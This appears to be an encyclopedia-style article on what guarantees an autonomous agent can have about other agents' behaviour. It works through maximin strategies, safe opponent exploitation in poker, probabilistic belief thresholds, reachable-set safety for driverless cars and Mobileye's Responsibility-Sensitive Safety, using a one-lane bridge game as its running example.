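# Guarantees about other agents' behaviour before an autonomous agent acts

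## What it means to have a guarantee about another agent

An autonomous agent is a system, such as a driverless car or a trading program, that observes its surroundings and chooses actions without a person approving each one. Most such agents share their surroundings with others, and many must act before they know what the others will do. Before acting, they can rely on a guarantee, which is a statement that an outcome holds, always or with at least a stated probability, for every behaviour of the others that a stated assumption allows. Game theory, machine learning, control engineering and the theory of distributed computing all produce such guarantees, and differ mainly in what they assume about the other agents.

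In October 2026, pedestrians in Austin, Texas, filmed a standoff between three driverless taxis, a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, called it the first three-way showdown on film. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), the cars met on a narrow street with parked cars along both sides. The Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab backed up to make room, came forward and backed up again, but the deadlock held. The cars came from different companies and had no way to agree on which should go first. The account rests on a bystander's video, so what each car was computing is unknown.

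### Policies, payoffs and games

An agent's policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, for every history it may observe. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) represents it as a function from histories to probability distributions over actions. Because a policy also covers situations that have never come up, two agents can behave identically in every recorded encounter and still act differently in the next one.

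A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent. A game consists of the agents, the policies open to them and the payoffs that each combination of policies brings. In a one-shot game, the agents choose once, without seeing each other's choices. In a repeated game, they play more than once, so each agent gets data about the others and has a reason to consider how its current choice will change what they do later.

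### Why agents are harder to predict than weather

Weather is hard to forecast, but publishing a forecast does not change it, and engineers can measure in tests how often machines fail. In principle, an agent could plan around other agents in the same way. If it knew all their policies, it could include them in its description of the world and plan as though it were alone. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes this reduction formally and extends it to an agent that does not know the policies. That agent assigns probabilities to the single-agent worlds that the others' policies might produce, and plans against the mixture. It is difficult to determine where those probabilities should come from.

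Other agents learn. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes the result as a moving target, because while one agent adapts to the others, they are adapting too, and the old data describe policies that nobody follows any more. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats a group of adaptive agents as a dynamical system whose variables include the agents' strategies. Such systems can produce cycles, runaway feedback or chaos. One of the report's cases is the flash crash of May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

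Agents also have goals. A driver's wish to get home alive makes the driver easier to predict. But unlike a storm, an agent with opposed goals looks for whatever its opponent failed to prepare for. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues mention attackers who keep changing their behaviour so that security guards have to guess.

Finally, the other agent may be modelling the agent that is modelling it. At a narrow gap, car A should go if car B will yield, and B will yield if it expects A to go. A forecast of B therefore has to contain B's forecast of A, which contains a forecast of B. (The modelling of other agents is a research field in its own right, which Albrecht and Stone surveyed in 2018.)

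### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee about another agent must specify the outcome promised, its probability, the behaviours of others that it covers, and when it holds. Without all four, a statement such as "the oncoming car will let us through" is a hope.

The guaranteed outcome may be an action by the other agent (it stops), an event involving both agents (they don't collide), or a payoff to the acting agent. The probability of that outcome may be 1 or lower. If it is lower, its meaning depends on which random events it refers to: the other agent's random choices, lost radio messages, or which agent the acting agent happens to meet.

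People stating a guarantee most often leave out which behaviours of the other agent it covers. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues criticise research on learning among other learners for making various implicit assumptions, which they illustrate with a predator that must learn to deal with a prey. The predator could assume that the prey behaves in a particular way, for instance as an enemy or a teammate, that the prey is modelling it, or that the prey's strategy stays fixed. It could also prepare for one strategy or a whole class. Each set of assumptions yields a different guarantee, and covering more behaviours usually means a weaker promise. Guarded optimality, a criterion that *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) adopts from earlier work, is an example. The agent's average reward must come close to that of the best possible reply against opponents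 in a chosen target set, but only close to a safety value against any opponent at all. When the agent meets copies of itself, the result must be one that no player could improve on without another losing, and no player may fall below the safety value.

The last part, when the guarantee holds, matters because a guarantee about the average encounter or the long run may not hold for this encounter. Suppose that nine in ten cars on a road wait with probability 0.999 and the tenth, from another maker, waits with probability 0.91. The average is just over 0.99, but a car that relies on that average to cross in front of the other maker's car runs a 9% risk of a crash. Long-run guarantees are even weaker for any single encounter. Conitzer and Sandholm's *AWESOME* presents an algorithm that provably learns to play optimally, in any finite repeated game, against opponents that are stationary or eventually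 become so. This is a strong result for an agent with time to learn, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum payoff in the early rounds or optimal play against opponents who never settle down.

### The bridge game

A small example makes the arithmetic concrete. Two agents reach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each must choose to cross or to wait without seeing the other's choice. These are the payoffs to one of them, "the agent" from here on:

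| | The other waits | The other crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent crosses** | 3 | −10 |
| **The agent waits** | −1 | 0 |

The table deliberately omits the other agent's payoffs because an agent on a real road often does not know them. Real encounters are also messier than the table. *Tesla Robotaxi and Waymo come head-to-head in Texas, see how they react* (Thompson, 2025) describes two cars that spent five minutes at a narrow opening before the Tesla gave way. Viewers suspected that a remote operator had stepped in.

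Before it chooses, an agent might want a prediction of what the other agent will do, or it might settle for a bound on what can happen to itself, which may require no prediction. An agent that waits loses at most 1, whatever the other does. *Competitive Safety Analysis* (2011) pursues guarantees of this kind, which hold "without relying on other agents' rationality". The highest expected payoff that an agent can secure in this way is its security level.

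An agent can also get a bound if someone checks the environment instead of the other agents' minds. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) starts from the utility an agent could earn if all the others kept to a default policy and did not interfere. In an "α-robust" environment, an agent that plans on that assumption will still collect at least a fraction α of that utility. If the undisturbed plan is worth 10 and α is 0.8, the agent will get at least 8 without having to predict what the others will do. However, someone other than the agent has to establish that the environment is α-robust.

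A guaranteed bound can still allow a poor result. An agent that always waits, facing another that always waits, loses 1 every time and never crosses the bridge. To do better, it must sometimes cross, and then it needs a belief about what the other agent will do.

Let q be the probability that the other agent waits. Crossing has an expected payoff of 3q − 10(1 − q) = 13q − 10, and waiting has an expected payoff of −q. Crossing is better when 13q − 10 > −q, that is, when q > 5/7, or about 0.714. At q = 5/7, both choices have an expected payoff of −5/7.

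An agent that maximises its expected payoff will cross when it thinks there is a 20% chance of a collision, because at q = 0.8 crossing is worth 0.4 and waiting −0.8. Many people would not want to ride in that car, and they might require it to cross only if the chance of a collision is at most 1%. Under this cap the agent needs q ≥ 0.99 to cross, so for every q between 5/7 and 0.99 it would wait where the payoff-maximising agent would cross.

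Someone who wants a 1% cap could instead give the maximiser a worse payoff for a collision, but the two approaches match only for particular stakes. With the original stakes, a collision payoff of −396 in place of −10 would move the threshold to exactly 0.99. If the collision payoff stays at −10 and the reward for crossing rises from 3 to 30, perhaps because the passenger is late for a flight, the maximiser's threshold falls to 10/41 and it will accept a collision chance of roughly three in four. The cap stays the same when the stakes change, which appeals to safety engineers but also means that a capped agent gives up large gains to avoid small excesses of risk.

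A cap on the probability of a collision also needs to specify whether it covers all encounters or only those in which the agent crosses. An agent that faces q = 0.8 and crosses at random in one encounter out of twenty collides in only 1% of its encounters, but the risk each time it crosses is still 20%. A cap meant to limit the risk of each crossing should apply to the probability of a collision given that the agent crosses.

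### How sure an agent must be when it acts

Suppose the requirement is that the other waits in at least 99% of the agent's crossings. Must the agent be 99% sure that the other will wait each time it crosses? Zamir and Moses (2020) answer the general form of this question in *Probably Approximately Knowing*. They start from a known principle for the deterministic case, that if a condition must hold whenever an agent acts, the agent must know that it holds when it acts. They then examine how much of this principle still holds when the requirement is only probabilistic.

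In their running example, two agents, Alice and Bob, should fire together. Each message between them is lost with probability 0.1, independently of the others. When Alice has the signal to go, she sends Bob two messages and fires two steps later, whatever Bob replies. If Bob receives at least one message, he replies "Yes" and fires; otherwise he replies "No" and does not fire. The probability that both of Alice's messages are lost is 0.01, so given that Alice fires, the two fire together with probability 0.99.

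Alice's belief that Bob will fire varies across these runs. With probability 0.891, she hears "Yes" and is certain that he will. With probability 0.1, his reply gets lost and her belief stays at 0.99. With probability 0.009, she hears "No" and fires anyway, certain that he will not. Her average belief is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, which equals the probability of success.

Zamir and Moses prove that an agent's expected degree of belief in a condition, taken over the occasions when it acts, equals the probability that the condition holds when it acts. An agent that acts only when its belief is at least p therefore meets a requirement that the condition hold with probability at least p when it acts. It also follows that the agent can raise this probability by not acting when its belief is low. For example, if Alice stops firing after a "No", the probability that Bob fires when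 she fires rises from 0.99 to 0.99899.

An agent can meet a requirement of p without having a belief of at least p every time it acts. It must reach that level at least once, but there is no minimum to how often. Zamir and Moses construct cases in which the agent's belief is nearly always slightly below the threshold. For a requirement of 0.95, their construction allows a belief of about 0.9495 in 99% of runs and complete certainty in the other 1%. The agent cannot act on much lower beliefs very often, because its average belief would then drop too far. If the condition holds with probability at least 1 − δε when the agent acts, then with probability at least 1 − δ its belief at that moment is at least 1 − ε. Setting both δ and ε to 0.1 gives the case the paper is named after, in which an agent that meets a requirement of 0.99 must have a belief of at least 0.9 on at least 90% of the occasions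 when it acts. At the bridge, an agent under the 1% cap may occasionally cross while only 95% sure, provided that surer crossings make up for it. An agent that crosses whenever its belief is just above 5/7 cannot meet the cap.

The theorems rely on assumptions that matter a great deal when the other party is a stranger. The condition must be independent of the action, given what the agent knows. This can fail when the agent chooses at random and the condition depends on the choice, for instance when the other car brakes only if it sees the agent set off. Independence holds if the agent's information determines its action, or if the past has already settled whether the condition is true. The action must also occur at most once per run, but this is a mild requirement, since one can label repeated actions by their time.

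The stronger assumption is that "belief" means the correct conditional probability, calculated from a known distribution over everything that can happen. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a car that is 99% sure because its designers guessed wrong. When a choice has no probability, Zamir and Moses fix that choice first and reason within what remains. The models have a common prior, a single starting distribution that all the agents share. *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (2025) calls it arguably "highly improbable" that agents ever pass through a stage at which they share the same beliefs about one another's beliefs.

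### Five positions on what to assume

The number q therefore has to come from somewhere, or the agent has to manage without it. There are five main positions on what it may assume about the others:

1. It may assume nothing, and choose a policy whose worst case it can live with.
2. It may assume fixed limits on conduct, such as how hard a car can brake or which traffic rules its driver will obey, and prepare for everything within them.
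3. It may assume statistical regularity, so that past behaviour, properly sampled, bounds how often the next prediction will be wrong.
4. It may assume that the others rationally pursue goals that it knows or can infer, and work out what those goals would lead them to do.
5. It may ask the others to open themselves to inspection or to bind themselves by commitments, so that it can check what they will do before it acts.

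## Assuming nothing about the others

An agent that assumes nothing about the others doesn't need to estimate q. For each of its policies, it works out the worst payoff the others could cause, then picks the policy whose worst payoff is highest. Game theorists call this a maximin strategy, or a minimax strategy if they count losses instead of gains. Its guarantee holds against every opponent, so it cannot fail because the agent had the wrong model of its opponent. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, add that an agent can compute the strategy before it meets any opponent, so it avoids the poor early play of a learner that is still gathering data.

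### The security level of the bridge game

The agent can guarantee itself a higher expected payoff than the −1 from always waiting if it chooses at random. Let x be the probability that it crosses. Its expected payoff is 3x − (1 − x) = 4x − 1 if the other waits, and −10x if the other crosses. The first amount rises with x and the second falls, so the worse of the two is highest where they are equal, at x = 1/14. Crossing with that probability gives the agent its security level, an expected payoff of −5/7, or about −0.71, whatever the other does.

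Crossing and waiting also both had an expected payoff of −5/7 when q was 5/7, which is no coincidence. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for two-player games with finitely many actions in which one player's gain is always the other's loss (zero-sum games). If u(s, t) is the first player's expected payoff when the players use strategies s and t, then

maxₛ minₜ u(s, t) = minₜ maxₛ u(s, t).

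The left side is the most that the first player can guarantee without knowing t, and the right side is the lowest payoff to which the second player can limit the first. Since they are equal, no other policy could guarantee more. At the bridge, a car trying to hurt the agent as much as possible would wait with probability 5/7, and against that car everything the agent can do earns −5/7. It follows, as Schmid (2021) notes in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, that in games like chess and poker, a player who takes each side in turn and uses a maximin strategy on both cannot lose on average against any opponent.

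The agent assumes nothing about how the others will choose, but it does assume that the table is correct, including its list of the other car's possible actions, and that the other car cannot see the agent's random draw. If the other car could watch the agent set off before deciding, it could turn every crossing into a collision, and the best result the agent could guarantee would be −1, by always waiting.

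The guarantee also concerns expected payoff, not safety on the road. Against a car that always crosses, the agent above collides every time it crosses, which is in 7% of its encounters. An agent that assumes nothing about the other car can never cross under the 1% cap on collisions per crossing.

### What a wrong model costs, and what caution costs

Poker programs give a good idea of how much damage a wrong model can do. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling observed seven programs for two-player limit Texas hold'em, typically for five million hands each. They modelled each program from the frequencies of its actions, then approximated the best response, which is the strategy that earns the most against that model. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750.

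Each response beat its own target, by between 33 and 2,170 per hand. Against the other programs the responses mostly lost, sometimes heavily. One target, A60, was so weak that the response designed for it won 2,170 per hand, yet A60 beat all six responses designed for other programs. Two programs differed only in how long the same algorithm had run, yet the response to one earned 30% less against the other than that program's own response did. Averaged over all opponents, the seven responses earned between −148 and 3. A program that played close to a maximin strategy, without modelling any opponent, averaged 56 and lost to none of the seven.

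But that cautious program won only 93 per hand from A60, over 2,000 less than it could have. Such forgone winnings are the main objection to worst-case planning. McCracken and Bowling point to a contest between rock-paper-scissors programs in which the player that used the maximin strategy of choosing at random came 20th out of 25. In the bridge game, the agent that crosses with probability 1/14 earns −5/7 against every car, even one that always waits, against which simply crossing would earn 3.

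### Risking a little

Researchers have answered the objection with methods for safe exploitation, in which the agent departs from its maximin strategy to take advantage of the others' apparent habits but limits how much it can lose by doing so. They usually measure this potential loss by exploitability. In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy's exploitability is how much more than the value of the game a best-responding opponent can win against it. A maximin strategy has an exploitability of zero.

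McCracken and Bowling call a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff is never more than ε below the security level. Their agent may use any model of its opponent, and plays the ε-safe strategy with the highest expected payoff under that model. At the bridge, with ε = 0.5, the agent may raise its probability of crossing from 0.071 to 0.121. It then gains 0.2 per encounter if the other car always waits, and loses the full 0.5 if the other car always crosses.

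If ε were fixed, a clever opponent could collect that loss in every round, so the agent adjusts ε after each one. It calculates its strategy's expected payoff against the opponent's actual action, then raises ε by the amount that payoff exceeded the security level or lowers ε by the amount it fell short. It then adds a small amount that shrinks over time.

In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, McCracken and Bowling set the grant added to ε in round t to 1/t. The agent starts with ε = 1, which permits any strategy. Suppose its model predicts scissors, so the agent plays rock. If the opponent plays paper, ε becomes 1 + 1/2 − 1 = 1/2. The agent may then play rock with probability at most 3/4, and at that limit it must play scissors the rest of the time. If the opponent plays scissors as predicted, ε becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.5, and the agent may keep following the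 model without restriction.

Since ε never drops below the latest grant, the agent's total expected shortfall never exceeds the sum of the grants so far. That sum is about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds, and its average per round approaches zero as play continues. McCracken and Bowling tried the method on the 24 programs from the contest that modelled their opponents. Fifteen scored significantly better with it and none significantly worse. The weakest, Peterbot, improved from −19,674 to 101, while the winner's score barely changed (4,123 to 4,116). The method limits a bad modeller's expected losses but can't turn it into a champion. The proof fails in games where an action changes the situation in later rounds as well as the immediate payoff.

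Searching all ε-safe strategies is infeasible in a game the size of poker, so Johanson and colleagues solve a modified game instead. Suppose the agent has a model of an older version of its opponent and expects the new version to play 75% of hands the same way. In the modified game, the opponent must follow the model with probability p = 0.75 and may do anything otherwise. The agent computes an equilibrium of this game, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The agent's strategy in that pair is called a restricted Nash response. With p = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

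Johanson and colleagues prove that for every p above zero the result is also the best ε-safe response for some ε, so the method gives up no winnings against the model at that level of safety. Existing algorithms for solving large poker games can compute it. They also found that a small sacrifice in winnings against the model removed most of the exploitability. The bridge game doesn't allow such a favourable trade-off, because it has only one decision and the agent takes on 0.5 of risk for every 0.2 of gain. Poker has many decisions, so a player can exploit mistakes at the points where doing so exposes the player least.

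In 2015, Ganzfried and Sandholm proved that an agent can exploit an opponent without risking any expected loss over the whole match, disproving their own earlier conjecture. Their result depends on what they call gifts, a concept that *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) explains and extends. An opponent makes a gift when it plays a strategy that is not a best response to at least one of the agent's equilibrium strategies, for example by folding an unbeatable poker hand.

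The agent keeps a running total of the gifts it has received, starting at zero. In one algorithm, it plays a best response to its model of the opponent only when the exploitability of that response is no greater than the total. Otherwise it plays an equilibrium strategy. After each round it adds or subtracts the difference between its expected payoff and the value of the game. Because it sees only one hand at a time and not the opponent's whole strategy, it estimates this difference conservatively, assuming that strategy is as strong as the observed cards and actions allow. The agent therefore never risks more than the opponent has already given it.

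Some games, however, contain no gifts. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy draws on average against every strategy, so every strategy is a best response to it and the agent accumulates no gifts however badly the opponent plays. The bridge game has no gifts either, because the maximin strategy earns −5/7 against any car.

The method also needs an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for a game as large as two-player no-limit hold'em, with about 10^161 decision points. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the approximate strategy the agent already has. An agent that exploits others is then guaranteed to do no worse than its starting strategy would in the worst case.

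### Losing at most a constant

If the agent will accept a small loss, fixed in advance, it can exploit opponents even where there are no gifts. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) start from two familiar ways to play a symmetric zero-sum game for T rounds. The first is minimax play, which never loses on average but may never win either. The second is a learning algorithm that can keep its regret to the order of √T, where regret is how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned than the agent did, against the same actions of the others. The algorithm's winnings against a weak opponent grow in proportion to T, but it can lose an amount of order √T against a strong one.

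Müller and colleagues prove that one algorithm can have both advantages. With costs scaled between 0 and 1, its expected regret against the minimax strategy is at most 1 over the whole match, and its regret against the best fixed strategy is still of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The algorithm needs to observe only the cost of the action it took.

The algorithm mixes the minimax strategy with a learner's recommendations, giving the learner a tiny weight at first. It keeps estimating how much better some other fixed strategy would have done than minimax. When the estimated advantage passes a threshold, it doubles the learner's weight, restarts the learner and begins a new phase. According to its estimates, the algorithm can fall behind minimax by at most 2^(k−1) in phase k, and it leaves the phase only when it is ahead by at least that much. So by the start of phase four, it has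 gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, and it can lose at most 8 in that phase. The difference is 1 in every phase, which gives the bound.

The guarantee requires the minimax strategy to have full support, which means that it plays every action with at least some probability δ > 0. Lattimore had already shown that this condition is unavoidable. If the safe strategy is a single action, an agent that stays within a constant of it must play that action nearly all the time, so it never finds out whether another action is better. Müller and colleagues' upper bound on regret grows as √T/δ, and they prove that no algorithm with constant regret against the safe strategy can in general beat the order of √(T/δ). This is because an agent can't detect that a rarely used action is slightly better without trying it more often, and if the action is slightly worse, trying it uses up the constant regret the agent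 is allowed.

When the minimax strategy leaves some actions out, the agent can run the algorithm on the remaining ones. It is still protected against losses, but its performance is measured only against the best strategy limited to those actions. This was the case when Müller and colleagues tested their algorithm on Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Over 1,000 rounds, it did not lose to either of its rivals. Against a player who always bet when holding a jack, the minimax strategy won nothing, while their algorithm played cautiously for a while and then won at nearly the best possible rate.

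The bridge game meets the condition, with δ = 1/14. Its payoffs span 13 points, so over any number of encounters fixed in advance, the agent's total expected payoff would be at most 13 below what the maximin strategy would have earned, which is not much more than the loss from one collision. The gains could be slow to arrive, though. With the constants used in the proof, an agent facing a car that always waits would need a run of over 13,000 encounters before it first doubled the learner's weight. The gains are also guaranteed only against opponents who don't react, since one who notices can switch to a minimax strategy.

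### Computing the worst case of each strategy before playing it

All these methods get their safety from the way they construct a strategy. In July 2026 Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, published a method that checks the finished strategy instead. They call it confidence-scheduled restricted responses. The user sets a budget for the expected loss per hand, and the agent starts with an equilibrium strategy. At a few checkpoints during a match it does the following:

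1. It compares how often the opponent has taken each action in each kind of situation with how often an equilibrium player would. It flags a difference only when a confidence interval, of a kind that stays valid under repeated checking, lies wholly outside a margin around the equilibrium frequency.
2. It builds a cautious model of the opponent, using the smallest deviation that the interval allows.
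3. It computes restricted responses to this model at several values of p, from 0 to 0.9.
4. For each candidate, it searches the whole game for the opponent's best reply and so finds the most that the candidate could lose.
5. It adopts a candidate only if that loss is within the budget.

The fourth step does not use the model. If the model is wrong, the agent may pick an unprofitable strategy, but it can't pick one that loses more than the budget, even against an opponent who knows the strategy and adapts to it.

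The main experiment used Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, and 24 scripted opponents. Half made one or two glaring mistakes, and half strayed slightly from equilibrium everywhere. Each match lasted 800 hands, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. Li and Huang compared their method with a "binary gate", which plays an equilibrium strategy, occasionally tests a suspected weakness, and switches to a full best response once its winnings confirm the weakness. They also compared it with a mixture that plays a best response to the model half the time and the equilibrium strategy otherwise, and with a restricted response with p fixed at 0.5.

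| Method | Mean gain late in the match (chips per hand) | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability of any strategy played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary gate | 0.034 | 11 of 24 | not certified |
| Simple mixture | 0.227 | 13 of 24 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, p = 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 of 24 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 13 of 24 | 0.150 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 24 of 24 | 6.11 |

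In the main result, the new method gained 6.2 times as much as the binary gate, but the gate is a weak baseline that lost money to three opponents. The restricted response with a fixed p did nearly as well as the new method and stayed within the budget, though nothing guaranteed that it would. In a separate test, a fixed p of 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65%.

With the same model, the simple mixture earned slightly more than the new method, but its exploitability reached 13.6 times the budget. A best response to a nearly perfect player is an extreme strategy, and a mixture that plays it half the time is about half as exploitable as the best response itself.

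Li and Huang also tested the agent against three kinds of adaptive opponent in Leduc hold'em, a larger version of it, and Liar's Dice. One computed a perfect reply every time the agent changed strategy, another pretended to be weak and then attacked, and the third played an equilibrium strategy for 400 hands before deviating. In all 36,000 hands, the expected loss stayed within the computed limit, allowing 0.005 chips for the solver's imprecision. The limit is a mathematical maximum, so the audit is a test of the software. The check does make a difference, since without a budget the same system lost 1.79 chips per hand to the perfect replier in Leduc hold'em.

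A per-hand budget is also a looser guarantee than the earlier ones. Over 800 hands it permits an expected loss of 120 chips, whereas Müller and colleagues' bound doesn't grow with the length of the match and the gift account permits no expected loss.

The agent needs no data about its opponent to play safely, but it does need data to exploit the opponent's mistakes. Li and Huang estimate that confirming a rise in some action's frequency from 10% to 28% takes around 1,000 observations, and an 800-hand match supplied only 40 to 155 for each kind of situation. In the longer trials, the share of subtly flawed opponents that the agent tried to exploit rose from 1 in 12 after 800 hands to 7 in 12 after 5,000. In the larger version of Leduc hold'em, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.3 chips per hand, but the agent won nothing from them because the situations where they blundered rarely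 came up.

The method also works only in games small enough to search completely. Leduc hold'em has 288 distinct decision situations, and the largest game in the study has 780. For comparison, two-player limit hold'em has about 9 × 10^17 game states. An approximate search can't yet replace a complete one, because it understates the possible loss if it misses the opponent's best reply. Li and Huang leave a sound approximation to future work.

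### More players, or partly shared interests

Nearly everything above concerns two players with exactly opposed interests. Most encounters on a road are different, because the other driver presumably also wants to avoid a crash.

An agent can still compute a security level against any number of others by treating them as a single opponent who controls them all. Schmid notes that this is no harder than the two-player problem. If anything, the security level is too pessimistic, because the others might have to coordinate their random choices to hold the agent to it. Müller and colleagues' bound also holds against any number of others, because their algorithm treats everyone else's behaviour as a source of costs and needs only a safe strategy with full support.

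In a zero-sum game, an agent has reason to be content with its security level, because a competent opponent will hold it to that level anyway. In other games it loses that reason. Suppose both cars at the bridge have the payoffs in the table and play the maximin strategy. They collide in about 0.5% of encounters and both wait in 86%, rather like the taxis in Austin. Each averages −5/7, whereas each would average 1.5 if they took turns.

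In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium strategies and maximin strategies are the same. With more players or partly shared interests, the two can differ, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees the equilibrium payoff only if the others play their parts in the same equilibrium. There may be several equilibria with different payoffs, and if each player picks its strategy from a different one, the result can be terrible for everybody.

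*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) proposes a compromise. The agent assumes that with probability ε its opponent will do whatever hurts the agent most, and that otherwise the opponent will respond in its own best interest. The agent then chooses a best response to that mixture. Ganzfried's example is two drivers heading for a single-lane bridge. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, each gets −10. The maximin strategy is always to swerve, while in the equilibrium that treats both drivers alike, each swerves with probability 0.9.

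When ε is below 0.1, the agent should still swerve with probability 0.9. A rational opponent goes straight one time in ten, and as long as the hostile part of the blend accounts for less than that, the rational part can go straight often enough to bring the total to one in ten. Once ε passes 0.1, the agent should always swerve. Other games have a middle range of ε in which the best strategy is neither the equilibrium strategy nor the maximin one. In Ganzfried's security game with three targets to defend, that range is between 0.314 and 0.569.

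A safe equilibrium exists in every game with finitely many players and actions, though computing one is in general at least as hard as computing an ordinary equilibrium. Choosing ε is the bigger difficulty. Ganzfried bases the choice on the agent's prior beliefs and knowledge of the domain, and suggests larger values where lives are at stake, as in driving. But to choose ε, the agent must again estimate what the other driver will do, and in Ganzfried's bridge example its policy depends on whether ε is above or below 0.1.

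## Assuming the others stay within physical limits and rules of conduct

On a busy road, someone is nearly always in a position to hit the agent. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car on a highway with other cars on every side. Nothing it does can stop another car from swerving into it, and a car that had to avoid such positions would never leave the parking lot. Human drivers manage by ruling out most of what others could do, for example by expecting the truck in the next lane to stay there, and preparing for the worst of what remains. An autonomous agent can do the same by applying the worst-case reasoning behind the security level to a smaller set of behaviours. Any guarantee it gets this way depends on which behaviours someone chose to include in that set.

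### Every place another agent could be

The most cautious approach assumes only that other agents stay within physical limits. A car can't jump sideways or stop instantly, so an engineer who knows its position, its speed and the limits of its brakes, engine and steering can compute its reachable set, which contains every place it could be after t seconds. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) computes this set by starting from the car's measured state and applying every control input the car is capable of, which gives all the states it could be in one time step later. The method discards impossible states, such as those with speeds above an upper bound, and repeats the process for as many steps as needed. It then keeps only the positions and adds the car's length and width. If the agent never occupies a place that is in the other car's set at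 that moment, the two cannot collide, whatever the other driver intends.

The sets of reachable positions grow quickly. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s² will be between 16 and 21 metres further on after one second, a range of 5 metres. The range is 20 metres after two seconds and 44 after three, because by then the car may have stopped after 25 metres or covered 69. A pedestrian who can walk at 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere in an area of 13 square metres after one second and 113 after three.

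At the bridge, physical limits are sometimes enough. Suppose the bridge is 30 metres long and the agent, starting from rest, accelerates at 2 m/s². Ignoring the length of the cars, it needs about 5.5 seconds to cross. An oncoming car at 20 m/s that accelerates as hard as it can covers 140 metres in that time. If the car is further away than that, the agent can cross without assuming anything about how the driver will behave. If the agent also assumes that the other car will keep to a speed limit of 20 m/s, 110 metres is enough. This assumption shortens the required distance by 30 metres, but the guarantee no longer holds if the driver speeds.

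The agent can keep moving even though the reachable sets grow over time, because its plan has to avoid them only until it can stop somewhere safe, and it can recompute them several times a second. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) extends the method to road users the agent can't see. A car may be hidden behind a parked van, so the planner assumes a range of positions and speeds for it, computes the reachable set from that range, and always keeps a fail-safe manoeuvre available. In three test scenarios at intersections, this prevented every collision, and the autonomous car still drove at a reasonable speed.

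### The freezing robot

In a crowd, the areas that a dozen pedestrians could reach soon merge and cover the floor. The robot then finds no safe move and stands still, often blocking people's way. Trautman and Krause studied this "freezing robot problem" in 2010.

More accurate forecasts are not enough to prevent freezing. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports the argument that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person will walk. If four people walk abreast down a corridor, their paths leave no gap, yet someone coming the other way gets through because they make room. A robot that treats their paths as fixed will never find the gap, since it opens only when the robot approaches. The robot therefore needs a model of how people and robots jointly avoid each other.

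Assuming that pedestrians will make room for a robot is much bolder than assuming a limit on their walking speed, because a pedestrian looking at a phone may not move aside. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) takes a more modest approach. The robot predicts where pedestrians will walk, works out the zone in which it would get stuck or obstruct them, and steers around it. This reduced freezing by more than 80% in challenging scenarios, but it does not guarantee that the robot will never get stuck.

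Engineers can also make the sets smaller by assuming that the others obey the law. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) computes all the space that another car could occupy, then removes any part the car could reach only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by ignoring a no-passing sign. This includes legal spots further on that the car could reach only by overtaking illegally.

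Another way is to observe the other car and assume that it will keep behaving similarly. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) tested sets of this kind in simulation. They contained the other car's planned position every time at one and two steps ahead, but only 90.67% of the time at five steps and 76.67% at ten. Most errors came when the car began a new manoeuvre. The paper treats these errors as not critical because the agent recomputes the sets before it reaches the later steps. But a corrected forecast helps only if the agent still has room to brake. When a set can be wrong, its usefulness depends on how often it is wrong, which conformal prediction regions address directly.

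### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye based their boundary on tort law, which requires people to exercise reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses this duty in formulas. It has five rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the resulting line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

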